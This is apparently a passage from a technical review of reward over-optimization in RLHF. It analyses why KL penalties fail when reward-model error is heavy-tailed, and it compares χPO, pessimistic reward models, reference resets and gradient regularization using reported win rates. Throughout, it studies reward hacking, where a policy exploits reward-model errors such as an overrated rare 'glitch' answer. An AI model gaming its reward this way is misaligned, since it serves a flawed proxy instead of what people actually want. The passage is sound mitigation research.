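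Gold reward can stop improving even when the error averages zero at every level of quality. In one of the paper's examples, gold reward is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when gold reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers with large positive errors. The paper says the average gold reward of the top-scoring answers approaches 0. It actually approaches 1, because answers with a gold reward near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score, but gold reward stops improving in either case.

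To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores on 16,000 answers from Llama 2 7B Chat looked roughly Gaussian, as did the smaller model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

Samples can miss extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found was about 2.6 points above Llama's average, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only 0.026 points. This is the opposite of the heavy-tailed case. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and a light-tailed score doesn't strictly rule out heavy-tailed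 error.

If reward models usually have light tails, the peaks Gao and colleagues measured need another explanation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that error and quality are dependent, because policies optimized toward high error also produce features people dislike. In that case, clipping the scores wouldn't help much. Clipping would prevent unlimited proxy reward, but the glitch in the earlier example caused damage with a score of only 2.

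### Rare answers need too little KL

If a policy moves all its probability to an answer that the reference policy gives with probability p, its KL divergence from the reference is ln(1/p) nats. Making the answer ten times rarer adds only 2.3 nats. But the answer also appears in about a tenth as many comparisons, so the variance of its estimated score is about ten times as large. The penalty therefore grows much more slowly than the uncertainty it is supposed to guard against.

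The KL penalty does not distinguish between outputs that are equally likely under the reference policy. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, points out that the tilted policy's preference between two such outputs depends only on their proxy scores. If the reward model ranks them wrongly, a larger β weakens the wrong preference but never reverses it.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* measured how much less accurate reward models become outside their training data. It labeled an answer from a training run unsupported if it contained any token that the reward model's training data did not support in that context. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between supported answers, but only 58.1% of those between unsupported answers. The proposed method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value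 and does not change the values of other tokens. Since a language model gives every token some probability, the user still has to choose a cutoff for what counts as supported.

Another approach is to use a divergence that grows faster for rare answers. In the table above, chi-squared divergence rises from 100,000 to a billion while KL falls toward zero. The gain in any reward is at most √χ² times that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy, so a chi-squared budget limits proxy reward even with this heavy tail. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a similar result for Rényi divergences, a family that includes ln(1 + χ²), for a class of tails where KL bounds fail. Practitioners still have to choose the size of the budget.

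### Chi-squared preference optimization

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* builds a stronger penalty into DPO with a one-line change. Let z = π(y)/π0(y) be the ratio of an answer's new probability to its original one. DPO uses β·ln z as the implicit reward. The new method, χPO, uses

β·(z + ln z),

and clips the difference between the two rewards in each comparison. This corresponds to a penalty of β·(χ²/2 + KL). The KL part is there because a pure chi-squared penalty can push an answer's probability to exactly zero, which breaks the derivation of the loss.

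When z is large, it dominates the logarithm, so an answer's probability grows roughly in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially. If rewards span a range R, the optimal policy can multiply an answer's probability by about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under the KL penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 11 and 22,000.

The earlier glitch example, in which a rare answer is badly overrated, shows the effect. These are the results for the exact optimum under each penalty.

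| β | Glitch, KL penalty | Gold reward, KL penalty | Glitch, χPO penalty | Gold reward, χPO penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32% | −0.05 | 0.7% | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | −1.99 | 1.6% | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 100% | −2.00 | 2.9% | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 100% | −2.00 | 11% | 0.68 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −2.00 | 99% | −1.97 |

The new penalty still fails if β is small enough, but it works over a much wider range of β values. It would do worse if the good answer were as rare as the glitch, because it holds back every rare answer.

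The guarantee compares the trained policy's gold reward with that of any target policy. Let e be the reward model's root-mean-square error on pairs of reference answers, and let C be 1 plus the target's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. Up to constants, the shortfall is at most

e·√C + β·C + e²/β.

The last term comes from the reward model's error on the trained policy's answers. This error can be about e·√(1 + χ²), but the penalty subtracts a multiple of β·χ². The error minus the penalty is therefore at most e plus a multiple of e²/β, however far the policy moves. The earlier regret bound for the KL penalty had a similar term but assumed that the error had light tails, whereas this bound requires only a small mean-square error.

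The best β is proportional to e/√C, which depends on a target policy that is not known in advance. According to a footnote, it is unclear how to select the best value from data. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, avoids the need to know C but makes the bound worse by a factor of √C. The constants also grow exponentially with the range of rewards. Like the a priori rules, the theorem therefore describes how β should scale without giving a usable number.

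One of the paper's examples has a safe answer worth 0.5, which the reference policy gives half the time. Two rare answers have probability 1/(2n) each. One is worth 1 and the other 0, but the n comparisons may include neither, so the reward model can easily mix them up. A worthless answer takes up the remaining probability. The paper says that no β gives DPO a favourable trade-off here, but a direct calculation is kinder to it. With n = 1,000 and the two rewards swapped, the tilted policy at β = 0.145 falls only 0.03 short of always giving the safe answer. Halving β raises the loss to 0.25. With the χPO penalty, the smallest loss is 0.003, at β near 0.05, and halving β raises it only to 0.005. (An appendix gives a more elaborate construction that is meant to defeat DPO at every β.)

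The experiments trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates are averages over three random seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

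χPO was far less sensitive to a small β and a long run, but the best results of the two methods differ by less than the variation between seeds. Comparing them at equal β also favours χPO, since its penalty contains the whole KL penalty plus another term. The text describes robustness over two orders of magnitude of β, but these values span only one. χPO makes β easier to tune without removing the need to tune it.

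### Making the reward model pessimistic

If a reward model scored unfamiliar answers low enough, the policy would avoid them without a KL penalty. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune an ordinary reward model toward this goal. At each step, they sample several answers per prompt and pick the one the current reward model scores highest. They then adjust the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to answers from the reference policy, while keeping it consistent with the human comparisons. As a result, answers keep high scores only where the comparisons support them.

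They tested the method on Reddit summaries with 1-billion-parameter Pythia models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the results against human-written summaries. The table gives win rates after PPO, with the KL from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2 nats) | 7.2% (192.6 nats) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6 nats) | 40.8% (114.0 nats) |

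With the pessimistic reward model, dropping the penalty raised the win rate by 4.8 points, but the result was only 0.6 points better than the usual combination of an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. A policy 114 nats from its reference can evidently still write decent summaries, which is further evidence against a universal KL budget. The gap was larger on a task of continuing film reviews positively, where the new method scored 98.3, PPO with a KL penalty 91.8 and DPO 95.0. Xu and colleagues also reimplemented χPO, which beat DPO on summaries by 39.2% to 38.8% but scored lower on film reviews, at 92.8.

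The theorem covers only policies that pick the best of n samples. With n = 64, such a policy has a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats from the policy it samples from, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a PPO policy 114 nats away.

The method replaces β with a weight that balances pessimism against fit to the comparisons. In theory, this weight depends on the amount of data and the range of rewards, but in their experiments Xu and colleagues took its value from an earlier DPO paper. The number of samples seems to matter less. When they used best-of-n instead of PPO, the win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.2% for n from 16 to 128, compared with 28.4% to 34.2% for the ordinary reward model.

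Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the degree of pessimism from β itself. Their reward model outputs a distribution of possible rewards for each answer, and the policy trains on

−β·ln E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average runs over that distribution. If the distribution is Gaussian, this equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Suppose that one answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and another is certain to be worth 1. At β = 1 the uncertain answer counts as 1.5 and still looks better. At β = 0.5 the two are level, and at β = 0.25 the uncertain answer counts as 0. Weakening the penalty thus makes the reward more cautious. The formula needs no separate pessimism weight, but someone still has to choose β. It also needs a trustworthy estimate of uncertainty, which ensembles provide only in part because their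 members share errors.

### Resets and gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and steer training toward policies for which it is accurate. They argue that reward hacking often occurs at narrow peaks, where a small change in the policy's weights sharply lowers proxy reward. At a flatter maximum, similar answers should get similar scores. If true quality also varies smoothly, then when two similar answers get very different scores, at least one score must be wrong, so avoiding narrow peaks avoids some errors. The proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, so it motivates the method for text but does not cover that case.

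Resetting the reference policy to the current one during training finds flatter regions indirectly. In a run with resets every 200 steps, the gradient spiked after each reset and shrank once the reward levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers. These are the resulting win rates on Reddit summaries, according to a gold reward model.

| Policy | Fixed reference | With resets |
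|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In theory, k rounds with resets have the same optimum as one round at β/k, so Ackermann and colleagues also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to β/i in round i. This decaying β clearly beat a fixed one but did not match resets. They attribute this to resets keeping the policy near the good region it has just found, whereas a smaller β only weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting point.

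Using resets still requires choosing β, as well as the interval between resets. The researchers searched β values from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets and from 0.03 to 0.1 without them. Longer intervals generally worked better but required more training.

Gradient regularization targets flatness directly by maximizing the proxy reward minus γ times the squared length of its gradient. To estimate the effect of this penalty, the software computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, and computes it again. In one set of runs, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which added little to the total time because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

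The researchers compared the methods on general instructions, using GPT-4.1 Nano to supply the preferences and judge the results. They searched for the best strength of each regularizer.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
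| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The researchers used win rate to decide when to stop each of these runs early, so the experiment depended on a substitute for gold reward throughout. When they repeated the whole pipeline for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, gradient regularization beat the KL penalty all three times. Resets did best once, with the most accurate reward model.

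Here γ replaces β, and Ackermann and colleagues say they had to tune it just as they tuned β. In a summarization test with one seed, the win rate was 48.7% at γ = 0.0003, 58.4% at 0.001 and 47.6% at 0.01. But a value carried over without tuning worked well on grade-school math with a language model as the judge. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy's true accuracy was 67.8%, compared with 55.5% with an untuned KL penalty and 1.9% with no regularization.

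Flatness is also an imperfect sign of accuracy. A reward model that consistently favours longer answers has no narrow peak for the method to avoid. The researchers warn that their method could even encourage reward hacking if a reward model is wrong across broad regions, though they did not observe this.

### The case for keeping the KL penalty

The KL penalty needs only the log-probabilities of sampled answers under the reference policy. A pessimistic reward model needs another stage of training, and gradient regularization needs a second gradient computation. Chi-squared divergence depends on the probability ratio itself. An answer with a log ratio of 50 has a probability ratio of about 5 × 10²¹, so a few answers can dominate any estimate of the divergence.

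The KL penalty also improved results in two comparisons. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, it raised the win rate from 7.2% to 40.2% with the ordinary reward model. In the instruction-following comparison, it outperformed training without regularization for all three model sizes. The early-stopping result from Gao and colleagues suggests that monitoring the KL can replace the penalty in some setups, but this still requires choosing the KL distance at which to stop. When the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, β doesn't need precise tuning to avoid harm, because reducing it never lowers gold reward.

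Ziegler and colleagues also used the KL penalty to keep answers coherent and varied. If two answers have the same score and the reference policy gives each half the time, the penalty keeps them equally likely. Pessimistic reward models and gradient regularization provide no incentive to keep both answers, but χPO does, because its penalty still favours the reference policy's proportions.

A developer could combine a repaired reward with a weak KL penalty to preserve fluency and variety. With the pessimistic reward model, adding a KL penalty lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%, but that penalty held the policy to 11.6 nats, and a much weaker one might lower the win rate less.
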